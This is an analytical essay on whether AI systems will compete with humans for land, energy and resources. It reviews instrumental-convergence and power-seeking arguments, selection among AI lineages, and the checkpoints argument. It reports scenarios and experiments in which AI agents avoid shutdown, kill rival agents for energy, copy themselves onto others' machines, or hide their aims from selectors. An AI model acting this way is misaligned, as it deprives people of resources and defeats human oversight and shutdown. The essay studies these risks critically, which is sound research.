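Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, brings the fixed factors back into the analysis. He accepts that new technology could offset scarcity and raise wages for many years after AGI arrives. He doesn't think it can do so forever, because productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AI leaves less land and energy per worker. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence because people die and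 labour becomes scarce again, but with AGI, wages can fall as low as the cost of powering a machine.

The two models mainly differ over when land and energy become scarce. The supply of both can still expand a great deal, so Restrepo's assumption may suit the first decades better and Barnett's the longer run. Barnett puts the chance of wages crashing below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses about wages, not survival, as he expects people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

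Cheaper goods would help workers only if prices fell faster than wages. In *The economics of transformative AI*, a lecture from December 2025, Korinek argues that wages will probably fall faster than energy prices, and many necessities, including food, take a lot of energy to produce. In his simulation, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, and then collapse. The number of American horses and mules also rose for years before peaking in 1918 and then falling, so a long period of rising demand for human work would not rule out a later fall.

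The remaining hope for wages is work that customers want a human to do. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises the possibility that this "relational sector" may stay scarce. Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable, since an AI therapist with enough computing power might make up for lacking it. Even if he is wrong, this work would not meet Korinek's condition about essential labour, because the customers are people, not machines. A barber and a music teacher can pay each other indefinitely, but to buy food they also need customers with a claim on the land.

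## Whether every expanding agent needs more resources

The machines in Korinek's model spend whatever they earn on more machines, which is why they can price people out of the land. People who give the usual reply to the niche objection make the same assumption when they say that any agent that keeps expanding will need more resources. That is close to true by definition, since an agent that used no more of anything would hardly be expanding. But it leaves open whether AI will expand, since a chess program on a laptop can play very well without expanding at all.

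People could tell an AI to expand, but they would still be choosing the growth and could change their minds. The reply works only if an AI would have a reason to acquire more resources than anyone asked it to.

### Why almost any goal could call for more resources

Resource convergence would give an expanding agent a reason to seek more resources. In a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot would still try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because almost any goal goes better with more of them, and it would have no built-in concern for anyone it hurt in the process.

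*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, argues that the robot could use more computing power, as well as money for chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also have a reason to hurry, because getting resources early would let it use them for longer and keep others from using them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its best-known form. He first argues that intelligence, in the sense of skill at prediction and planning, can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant AI might want nothing except to count grains of sand. The case for resource convergence then runs as follows:

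1. An AI has some final goal and does whatever it predicts will serve that goal best.
2. For a very wide range of goals, more energy, matter and computing power make success more likely or more complete.
3. A capable AI will work this out, even if nobody gave it a desire for resources.
4. So it will try to get more of them, unless getting them costs more than they would add.

Nothing here depends on hunger or breeding, so if the argument works, it answers the niche objection directly.

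Bostrom also explains why such an AI might never have enough. It could use extra resources to think faster, keep backup copies of itself or build stronger defences. Even an AI that cared only about one small region could use resources from outside to protect it. Acquiring resources should also get easier as technology improves, so the AI might keep doing so even when each addition helped only a little.

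Bostrom allows that an agent may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources if it lacks easy ways of doing so, or if rivals of similar power have already taken what there is. His firmest prediction is therefore about a single superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. He admits that the strategic considerations are poorly understood for a world with thousands of competing AI systems.

### Goals that a limited amount would satisfy

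Some goals are satiable, meaning that limited resources can fully meet them. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. He argues that even this AI might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, because it could never be completely sure that it had counted correctly.

This argument works only if checking uses up nothing that the AI cares about, as Bostrom himself says. Suppose the AI thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it has miscounted, and each check halves that chance. The first check raises its chance of success by one in 2,000, the second by one in 4,000, and so on. If the AI minds using the electricity for a check as much as it minds a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it stops after nine checks, so a slight preference for saving electricity is enough to keep its demands small.

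The wording of the goal matters more than the number of paperclips. An AI that has to make 32 paperclips by Friday has little use for anything after Friday, but one that has to keep 32 paperclips safe forever has a reason to guard against thieves, floods and eventually the death of the sun. Many of the jobs people give AI systems today have an end point, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight, though a goal like "increase the company's profits" has none.

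Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a paperclip-making AI in an economy without markets or police, where stronger agents can take everything that weaker ones own. Gans shows that the AI takes all the resources if it is stronger than every human and would still gain from a little more even if it already had everything. If the amount that is best for it is less than the total, it leaves some for people, though they may still have less than before.

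At first, an AI that makes paperclips might have no use for most of the world's resources, because paperclips need metal. Gans therefore lets the AI spend resources on research to learn how to make paperclips out of more kinds of material. This is a problem for the niche objection because an AI that does its own research could find uses for things it has no use for now, even though silicon chips and human bodies need different materials.

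Gans also considers an AI that starts out weak and must spend resources to become stronger. Suppose people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest. An AI that can overpower a share s of them collects 100s units, but becoming that strong uses 80s² units. The AI gains the most when s is 0.625, so it robs the weakest five-eighths of people and leaves the rest alone, because becoming strong enough to rob more people would use more resources than it brought in. If becoming that strong used only 40s² units, the AI would rob everyone. So an AI with an insatiable goal may still stop, but only if gaining more power would take enough resources.

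Gans then offers a more hopeful argument. If an AI can become more powerful only by building a second AI that specialises in acquiring power, it faces the same problem that people have with AI, because the second AI might take everything, including the resources the first needs to make paperclips. A sensible paperclip maker would therefore never build it. This argument depends on the first AI being unable to improve itself while keeping its own goals, and Gans says he cannot settle whether that is true.

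Even if he is right, his conclusion is too strong. He writes that an AI that couldn't seize resources would have to trade for them, so it could not make people worse off. In Korinek's example, every exchange was voluntary, but people with only their labour to sell couldn't live on their wages.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, and critics suspected them of imagining that machines would behave like ambitious people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the matter mathematically. They studied a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function lists how much each state is worth to the agent, so it serves as the agent's goal. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it by averaging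 how well the agent could do from a given state over many reward functions.

In the paper's main example, the agent begins at a fork. It can shut down for good, enter a room on the left that has one place where it can stay, or enter a room on the right that has two. It can't return to the fork. If the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and we ignore the places it passes through, it will head for whichever of the four resting places has the highest reward, including shutdown.

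The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four places in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the top reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the best plan is to avoid it. Nobody gave the agent a wish to survive. It avoids shutdown in most cases because there is one way to be off and several ways to be on.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one choice leads to a copy of every option another choice offers, and perhaps to more, then it is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the other choice is. In the example, they proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raised this to at least three-quarters, in line with the count above. In the video game Pac-Man, where a living player can end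 up in many different situations, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

These results hold only for an agent that behaves optimally in a world with a finite number of states. "Most" goals means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally. Real systems are seldom optimal, and developers don't choose rewards at random from these rearrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points, though they expect their main conclusions to apply more widely.

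The theorems are also about keeping options open, and they include no second agent who might need the same land or electricity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that an agent that cared enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Of their claims, this one matters most to the niche objection.

### The philosophers' objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who rely on resource convergence conflate several claims. One is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. Another is that the agent will pursue power, and a much stronger one is that it will pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the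 law. An AI with several values might hold back in the same way.

The comparison with a bank robber may be too narrow, because lawful expansion can also displace others. A palm-oil company might never rob a bank, but it clears the orangutans' forest after buying the land legally. An AI that respected property and the law could likewise outbid people for land without seeking control over humanity. To avoid harming them, it would have to care about the effects of its purchases, which most companies don't.

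Thorstad's best-known objection to the theorems replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 resting places and the rest of the world has three, the highest reward lands in Dreamland in 97% of rearrangements. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would then go there and stay. Either adding Dreamland is an easy technical fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In the second case, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of sheep-counting states, or from the number of ways of being switched on.

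Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about real agents by rearranging rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who robs old ladies, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person, because his upbringing made his actual values far more likely. Training shapes an AI's goals too, and modern language models understand why human morality rules out some ways of reaching a goal. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

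This last objection is the strongest because it shifts the question from all possible goals to the goals that training produces. It does not establish how reliably training produces good goals. GPT-4o's answer shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, which is weak evidence about what it would do while carrying out a long task of its own.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with randomly drawn desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and that preserve their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but denies that this gives an agent a reason to disempower people. Without people, for example, the agent would have fewer others to interact with, and so fewer options. Gallow concludes that showing AI will seek power in a harmful way requires further assumptions about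 what it wants. Nate Sharadin is sceptical of arguments from instrumental convergence in general. He argues that they need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the leading accounts don't support the alarming conclusion.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He agrees that the existing proofs are too narrow but finds some truth in the original idea. He considers an agent that chooses whatever has the best expected result by its own standards. His only assumptions about its goals are that the agent isn't indifferent to everything and that every outcome is equally likely to be the one it likes.

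For Tarsney, an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of results, or the same results more reliably. He proves that if one choice offers everything another does and something extra, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If the choice improves the agent's chances of achieving every possible result, the agent is practically certain to take it, and will even run a small risk to do so. Money, energy and computing power come close to doing this, because they help with almost any project. Tarsney warns that this involves quite a bit of idealisation, since no resource helps with everything.

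Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, which makes it hard to say which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One path lets an agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the others takes the first path, which guarantees it a good result. If it wants only one outcome, it takes the second, which gives it a half chance of success instead of a third. Nobody can say which path gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can avoid this problem entirely.

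This is less reassuring when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything it wants. Such power would help with nearly every goal, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents in that position, unless they are already doing very well or would have to give up a lot to try. In a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals and risks, he thinks the argument may have relatively little predictive power. His conclusion is close to Bostrom's own exceptions.

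Tarsney also distinguishes gaining power from taking it from others. If five friends are ordering a pizza and each will go along with anyone's suggestion, all five have complete power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which is closer to the situation with land and electricity.

An AI might also dislike seeking power, whatever it could gain by it. Tarsney allows for this but argues that someone who knows nothing about an AI's values has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. Developers know more than that because they can train against power-seeking, and the better they are at it, the weaker this argument becomes. But Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry us, and a developer who had lowered it to 5% would still have a problem.

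### Selection among many agents

Another defense of the usual reply doesn't depend on what a typical AI wants. Among many agents, the ones that expand will end up with most of the resources, even if they start as a small minority.

Suppose that 100 AI systems each hold one unit of resources. Ninety-nine are content with that, while one reinvests what it earns, so its holdings grow by 10% a year. After about 48 years, it holds as much as the other 99 combined, and after about 71 years, it holds nine-tenths of the total. The share of AI systems with modest goals at the start is therefore a poor guide to who will later hold most of the resources.

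An AI system could spread without wanting resources, as Gause's *Paramecium aurelia* did. This could happen just because it earned more for its owners than other systems did and they spent the money on running more copies.

This kind of selection requires that systems differ in their tendency to expand and that their copies or successors inherit the difference. Expansion also has to provide the means for further expansion. If an AI's tenth power station earned it much less than its first, growth would slow. Selection also requires that nobody stop the growing system, which is a large assumption, since the other 99 systems and their owners would have decades to notice it. Whether families of AI systems meet these conditions depends on how developers copy and change the systems.

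People could also select against heavy resource use. They bred dogs from wolves by keeping the animals that were useful and easy to live with, and a company can likewise drop an AI system that is expensive to run. As long as people decide which systems get copied, the successful ones may be those that use few resources and do as their owners ask. The argument is much more worrying if systems can pay for their own copies.

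The example also shows that the growing system's share can rise without the others losing anything. The 99 modest systems still hold 99 units after 71 years. They lose only if the growing system runs out of unclaimed resources and can take or buy theirs. So even a successful selection argument doesn't show when people would start to lose what they need, or whether they would have given it up by then.

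Tarsney's analysis applies best to an agent without rivals, and the selection argument to a world with many competing agents. An agent without rivals has the most to gain from power, but modest goals wouldn't put it at a competitive disadvantage. In a crowded world, it is harder to predict what an agent will do from its goals, but competition can favour agents that expand. Someone who hopes rivalry between AI systems will keep them all in check therefore has to explain why it won't also select for growth.

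### AI agents in short supply

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave when resources run short. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language model agents on a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents gather food. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and reproducing used 150. An energy source provided 50. Agents could also share energy, send messages, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami explained these rules to the agents and warned them that they would die without energy, but didn't tell them to survive or reproduce.

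When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being instructed to, and their numbers grew exponentially for 200 steps. In another version, capped at 60 agents, those running on GPT-4.1-mini mostly stopped moving once they had ample energy and could no longer reproduce, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. The GPT-4.1-mini agents acted as though they had enough, but the cap may partly explain this.

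The harshest test put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no energy to find. In a separate test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure that lay beyond a deadly patch of poison. The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Killed the other agent | Killed it when told this was a game | Shared energy | Went through the poison as told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
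| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The sharing figures come from the version without the sentence about a game. Masumori and Ikegami see evidence of a survival instinct, which they think the models absorbed from human writing about scarcity and danger. If they are right, the niche objection would face a problem unrelated to resource convergence, because an AI could pick up human habits of competing for resources without having human needs.

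But the evidence is weak. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but the percentages in its table are consistent with six per entry. If there were six, GPT-4o killed in five of them without the sentence about a game and in one with it. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. Killing also did little for the attacker, which gained at most about 20 more turns in a world without food. And the agent had instructions to describe its "thoughts and feelings" on every turn, which encourages a language model to write as a desperate character in a story.

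The poison test has another explanation. An agent that expects to die on the way may turn back because it couldn't deliver the treasure if it died. It would then be preserving itself for the sake of the task, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, rather than from instinct.

The table also doesn't support the paper's claim that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. If nearly all capable agents were bound to take what they could, the models should have behaved more alike. The differences fit Thorstad's view that training matters more than the number of possible goals. However, GPT-4o's answers to Thorstad ruled out ever harming people to cure cancer faster, yet in the simulation it usually killed its neighbour. The victim was only a piece of software, so GPT-4o didn't contradict itself, but its good answers in conversation didn't predict how it would act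 in the simulation.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a different problem, in which too many agents try to use the same resource at once. Seven agents, running on very small language models, shared a resource such as a charging station, which could serve between one and six of them at a time. In each round, every model predicted how many agents would try to use the resource, and a separate program turned that prediction into the probability that the model's own agent would try. An agent gained a point if it used the resource when there was room or stayed away when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. Johnson ran most versions of the experiment 20 times, for 500 rounds each.

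When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, a mix of different models that learned from their scores overloaded it more often than agents that chose at random. When it could serve more than about half, the learning agents did better. When it could serve only one, a version in which the agents also formed groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson also cites Mori and colleagues, who put much larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same game and found that the more capable ones did worse.

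The comparison favors the random agents more than it appears to. Johnson set their chance of trying to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so with seven agents and room for two, each tried two times in seven. This gave them a good strategy from the start, while the language models never learned the capacity. The game shows that AI systems can overload a shared resource even if none of them seeks more than its turn. It can't show whether they would try to get more, because agents had no way to store resources, take them from others or multiply.

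Neither experiment tests resource convergence very directly. Masumori and Ikegami gave most of their agents no goal, so those agents couldn't seek energy as a means to one. Johnson's agents couldn't accumulate anything. Most of the models are also well behind those that companies use now. A better test would give a current system an ordinary job that a small budget covers, leave more money and computing power within its reach, and record how much it takes when someone else needs them.

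## Whether AI systems reproduce, and whether they still need people

The premise that AI does not reproduce in a habitat it shares with humans supports the niche objection less than it seems to, because a population can grow without reproducing itself. Tractors do not breed, but factories kept building them until few draft horses were left on farms. Reproduction still matters because, if AI systems pass on their traits, natural selection could gradually change what they are like. The argument that growing systems end up with most of the resources depends on this kind of inheritance.

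### Selection among AI lineages

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals have to differ, some have to survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring have to resemble their parents in the traits that affect survival and reproduction. None of these conditions requires DNA. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich note that Darwin applied natural selection to languages.

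AI lineages meet all three conditions, at least loosely. Companies train models that differ in skill, price and manner. They run many thousands of copies of a popular model and retire an unpopular one. A model's successor usually inherits much of its training recipe and code, and sometimes learns from text that the older model wrote.

The resemblance to biology is weaker in the details. Plant and animal cells make at most about one lasting error for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy, and those errors supply the variation that selection acts on. A copied file of model weights is normally identical to the original, so new variants appear mainly because engineers make them on purpose. Engineers can also foresee some of the effects of a change, make large changes at once, and borrow ideas from rival lineages. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution,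 and that borrowing mixes lineages so much that selection can no longer act on them effectively.

The point about borrowing is doubtful. Bacteria take genes from distant relatives all the time, and this helps them become resistant to antibiotics faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI system might do something similar, by working out which abilities it needs to survive and then finding code that provides them.

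Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects selection to produce selfish systems even if nobody wants them. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the first agent's options and a few more, so it will tend to earn more. Other companies then copy it or lose business. Hendrycks thinks competition will also push companies to remove human checks that slow their systems down, which gives selection even more influence over which systems spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand an AI's influence at people's expense, such as an AI manager's readiness to lay off thousands of workers. Hendrycks does not use the word to mean that a system has selfish feelings.

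Boudry and Friederich reply that the result depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeders have produced meek and obedient animals by letting those breed and killing or sterilising the ones that bit people. This meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as selection in the wild does. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild, and by the biologists' standard today's AI systems are more thoroughly domesticated than house cats, most of which choose their own mates.

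They add that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. A system that understood how people choose among models might also hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would have to be selfish already, so selection for selfishness can't explain how it got that way. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it gives forecasters little reassurance, because a system could acquire the same aims through resource convergence or by imitating human writing.

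Domestication also only weakly supports the niche objection. Farmers control cattle breeding almost completely, yet cattle have taken over a great deal of land where wild animals used to live. The farmers benefited at the expense of those animals, which had no part in the arrangement. Similarly, if AI stays domesticated, its owners may do very well while other people lose land or electricity to it.

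### Breeding and running wild

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems count as successful and which reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment and selection happens without anyone directing it. Boudry and Friederich agree that the ecosystem scenario would be dangerous, because systems would compete for money and computing time, and those that best resisted removal would spread. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry points out that centuries of effort have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.

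Boudry thinks this is further off than Müller and his colleagues suggest. In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and that some have made unauthorised copies by breaking into other machines. They acknowledge that this copying did not arise through evolution, but think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

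A copy also needs hardware to run on. *The Next Ecology*, a forum post that predicts self-replicating AI by the end of 2027, estimates that the hardware for a single leading model costs about a million dollars, and few thieves could hide that much equipment for long. Smaller models need much less. Either way, the copy uses chips and electricity that somebody else wanted. The premise about reproduction is therefore wrong about the habitat, because AI systems multiply on hardware that people own and power that people use. It is closer to the truth about control, since people order nearly all of this copying.

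Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, as a breeder judges a dog, and will miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails catastrophically in one task out of 100,000. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give the system a billion tasks, it will fail this way about 10,000 times.

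Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators can't use it until somebody defines it in measurable terms. That seems right, because a company that lets AI systems design, test and choose their successors, but has a manager approve the result, is somewhere between the two.

### Could people and AI merge?

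Both scenarios treat people and AI as separate populations. Rainey and Hochberg suggest in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that the two might become so interdependent that selection acts on the combination. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) compares this to the origin of complex cells. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that ended up inside another cell. A mitochondrion no longer competes with its host for a niche, because neither can live without the other.

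If this happened to people, the niche objection would in a sense be right, though not in a way everyone would welcome. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes and can't leave the host cell, and the comparison doesn't show which of the two people would resemble. Such a transition would also require much more than heavy use of AI. An earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, reserves the term for cases where a clearly defined new unit of selection appears. A family and its AI assistant would have to succeed or fail together and pass the partnership on to their children, whereas people today can easily change assistants.

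### Dependence as protection

A better argument for coexistence is that AI still depends on people. Richards and colleagues think a superintelligence would recognise this dependence and try to preserve humanity, because people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people. They therefore consider mutualism, in which each population benefits the other, far more likely than competition.

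The argument that machines depend on people predates the computer. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) opens with a passage from "Darwin among the Machines", which the English novelist Samuel Butler published in 1863. Butler thought that machines would treat us kindly because their existence is "as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". But in the same article he predicted that people would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people.

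Butler's comparison shows the weakness of the argument. People depend on other animals for food, and they keep billions of chickens in cages. They depend on plants for oxygen, and they have cut down a large share of the world's forests. Dependence gives the stronger party a reason to keep enough of the weaker one, in whatever condition serves its purpose. If AI needed 50 million people to run mines, factories and power stations, it would have a reason to keep those people alive and working, but not to leave enough land for the other eight billion.

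Dependence doesn't imply mutual benefit either. A tapeworm can't live without its host, but it makes the host worse off. The relevant condition is that an AI system does worse when it harms people. Korinek's exception for essential human labour is the economic version of this condition.

### What AI still needs people for

In late 2026, no chain of production from the mine to a working data centre runs without people, though AI depends on them least in research.

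Much of AI research consists of code, mathematics and experiments on computers, so AI systems can do it without hands. In a neighbouring field, Lo and Zhao devised the idea and framework for their paper themselves, but used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the model and to derive several of the mathematical results. They also note that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single famous mathematics problem in September 2026.

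Chip factories move silicon from machine to machine automatically, but people install, adjust and repair the machines, whose parts come from suppliers in many countries. Crews still build data centres much as they build other large buildings, by pouring concrete, pulling cable and connecting transformers.

Robots could in principle take over this work. Richards and colleagues predicted in 2023 that robotics would not keep pace with AI, because AI improves quickly in a digital world where copying is almost instant. Their reasoning still partly holds, since somebody has to build each robot, and a robot can practise on real cables only as fast as the cables allow. But once one robot has learned a task, its software can be copied to every other robot of the same design, so progress could be slow for years and then spread quickly.

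This pattern supports the objection in part, because AI's physical dependence on people may last a long time. AI would have to replace people at every step of the chain before it could do without them. But the pattern also weakens the objection, because researchers decide what AI systems will be like. If AI takes over their work first, people could lose that control while still doing the repairs AI depends on.

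### The checkpoints argument

Richards and colleagues have a second line of defence. Each step towards an economy without people would be a checkpoint at which people could notice the danger and stop. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this argument out formally:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints. These include building it, giving up control of its resources, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
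2. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues separate the checkpoints that come before a superintelligence exists from those that come after, and find the later ones unconvincing. A system that greatly exceeds people in nearly every mental skill could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into networks and keep copies of itself in many places. It might also be so deeply built into power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great damage.

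Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision whether to build such a system more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger before they finish the system, and every developer capable of building it would have to hold back. They doubt that either will happen. New models have shown abilities that their makers did not predict, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, called for in 2023.

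The case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. An AI that can persuade anybody of anything could easily get past a checkpoint, but nobody knows whether such an AI is possible, and persuasion alone doesn't build a chip factory. Against a less extreme system, the off switch is more effective than Swoboda and colleagues allow. Governments have also shown that they can act. *The Next Ecology* records that the US government suspended access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 on national security grounds.

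However, that suspension lasted less than three weeks, which points to a difficulty with the second premise. An opportunity to intervene isn't much use if intervening is expensive and the danger at each step looks small. A company that replaces its last night-shift technicians with robots saves money at once, and nobody there would have reason to see that decision as the one that made humanity dispensable.

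### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao ask whether dependence would lead natural selection to favour AI systems that help people. They count AI systems in "instances", each the computing power needed to run one copy of a standard model. Instances in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure. A generation is one cycle of training and release. This now takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation.

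In each cycle, an instance is either self-directed, putting all the resources it earns into making more instances, or aligned, using a share of them for a service to people, such as public health. Helping people therefore slows a lineage's growth, and the benefit doesn't automatically come back to it. If healthier people run better power stations, every lineage gets the electricity, including those that contributed nothing.

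Scientific American illustrates the same problem with two future countries run by AI. One spends lavishly on its people, who no longer contribute much to the economy. The other spends more on technology and becomes powerful enough to take over the first.

Lo and Zhao respond that AI lineages sometimes fail. A flaw in shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown can affect every instance in a lineage at once. Somebody then has to restore the instances, and people may prefer to restore those that have been useful. Helping people is therefore like insurance, a small sacrifice in ordinary times that brings a large benefit after a disaster.

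For example, suppose that helping takes 20% of an instance's resources and that one cycle in ten ends in a shared failure. After a failure, people restore 80% of the aligned instances and, by mistake, 20% of the self-directed ones. AI can't restore itself. Three lineages start at the same size and go through nine normal cycles and one failure:

- The first never helps people. It grows fastest in normal cycles, but people restore only 20% of it after the failure.
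- The second has a fifth of its instances helping at any time, so it grows 4% less per normal cycle. After nine cycles it is 69% as large as the first. People then restore 32% of it, which is 1.6 times the first lineage's share, and it finishes 11% larger.
- The third always helps. People restore 80% of it, but by then it has fallen so far behind that it finishes only about half as large as the first.

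No system in this example cares about people or plans ahead. The lineage that helps some of the time wins only because it grows more in the long run.

### The central condition

Lo and Zhao work out which mixture grows fastest. When people give AI nothing except restoration after failures, the result can be written as

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + q)/(2s − 1).

The symbols mean the following:

- f is the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours. A negative result counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1.
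- p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle.
- c is the share of its resources that an instance gives up by helping.
- s is the accuracy of people's targeting. It is the chance that they restore an aligned instance, while 1 − s is the chance that they restore a self-directed one. It must be above 0.5.
- q is the lineage's ability to restore itself, divided by people's ability to restore it.

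The first term is the value of the insurance, which is larger when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The second term subtracts the protection a lineage gets without helping, either because people restore the wrong instances or because the lineage can restore itself.

In the example, p is 0.1, c is 0.2, s is 0.8 and q is 0. The first term is 0.5 and the second is 0.9 × 0.2/0.6, or 0.3. So f is 0.2, which is why the lineage with a fifth of its instances helping came out ahead.

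If p and c stay the same, modest changes in the other two numbers make a large difference:

| Accuracy of targeting (s) | AI's ability to restore itself, relative to people's (q) | Share of aligned behaviour favoured (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0 |

Selection stops favouring any help when people's accuracy falls below about 74%, even if AI depends on them completely. It also stops when AI can restore itself a little over half as well as people can, even if people never make a mistake. So the protection that Richards and colleagues expect from dependence could disappear well before AI is independent.

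### How the incentive wears away

An AI lineage could spend resources on its own repair systems instead of on helping people. In the example, if people's ability to restore an instance is set at 1, each unit of resources spent on helping yields a lineage three extra units of restoration. Once a unit spent on self-repair yields more than three, selection eliminates helping. The change is abrupt, so a long record of helpful behaviour would give little warning of it.

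Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, they can restore a smaller fraction of the population as it grows. The lineage's own ability to recover, however poor, then matters more.

People may also stop targeting. Checking which systems have been helpful takes time and money, but people who never check still benefit from helpful AI. Lo and Zhao show that people who don't check then leave more descendants, until nobody checks. This part of the model is the least convincing, because it treats checking as an inherited trait. People can learn to check in a week, and governments can tax everyone to pay for inspectors. People are tempted to leave the work to others, but they have often overcome that temptation, for example with food inspection.

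### Whether help is enough for people to survive

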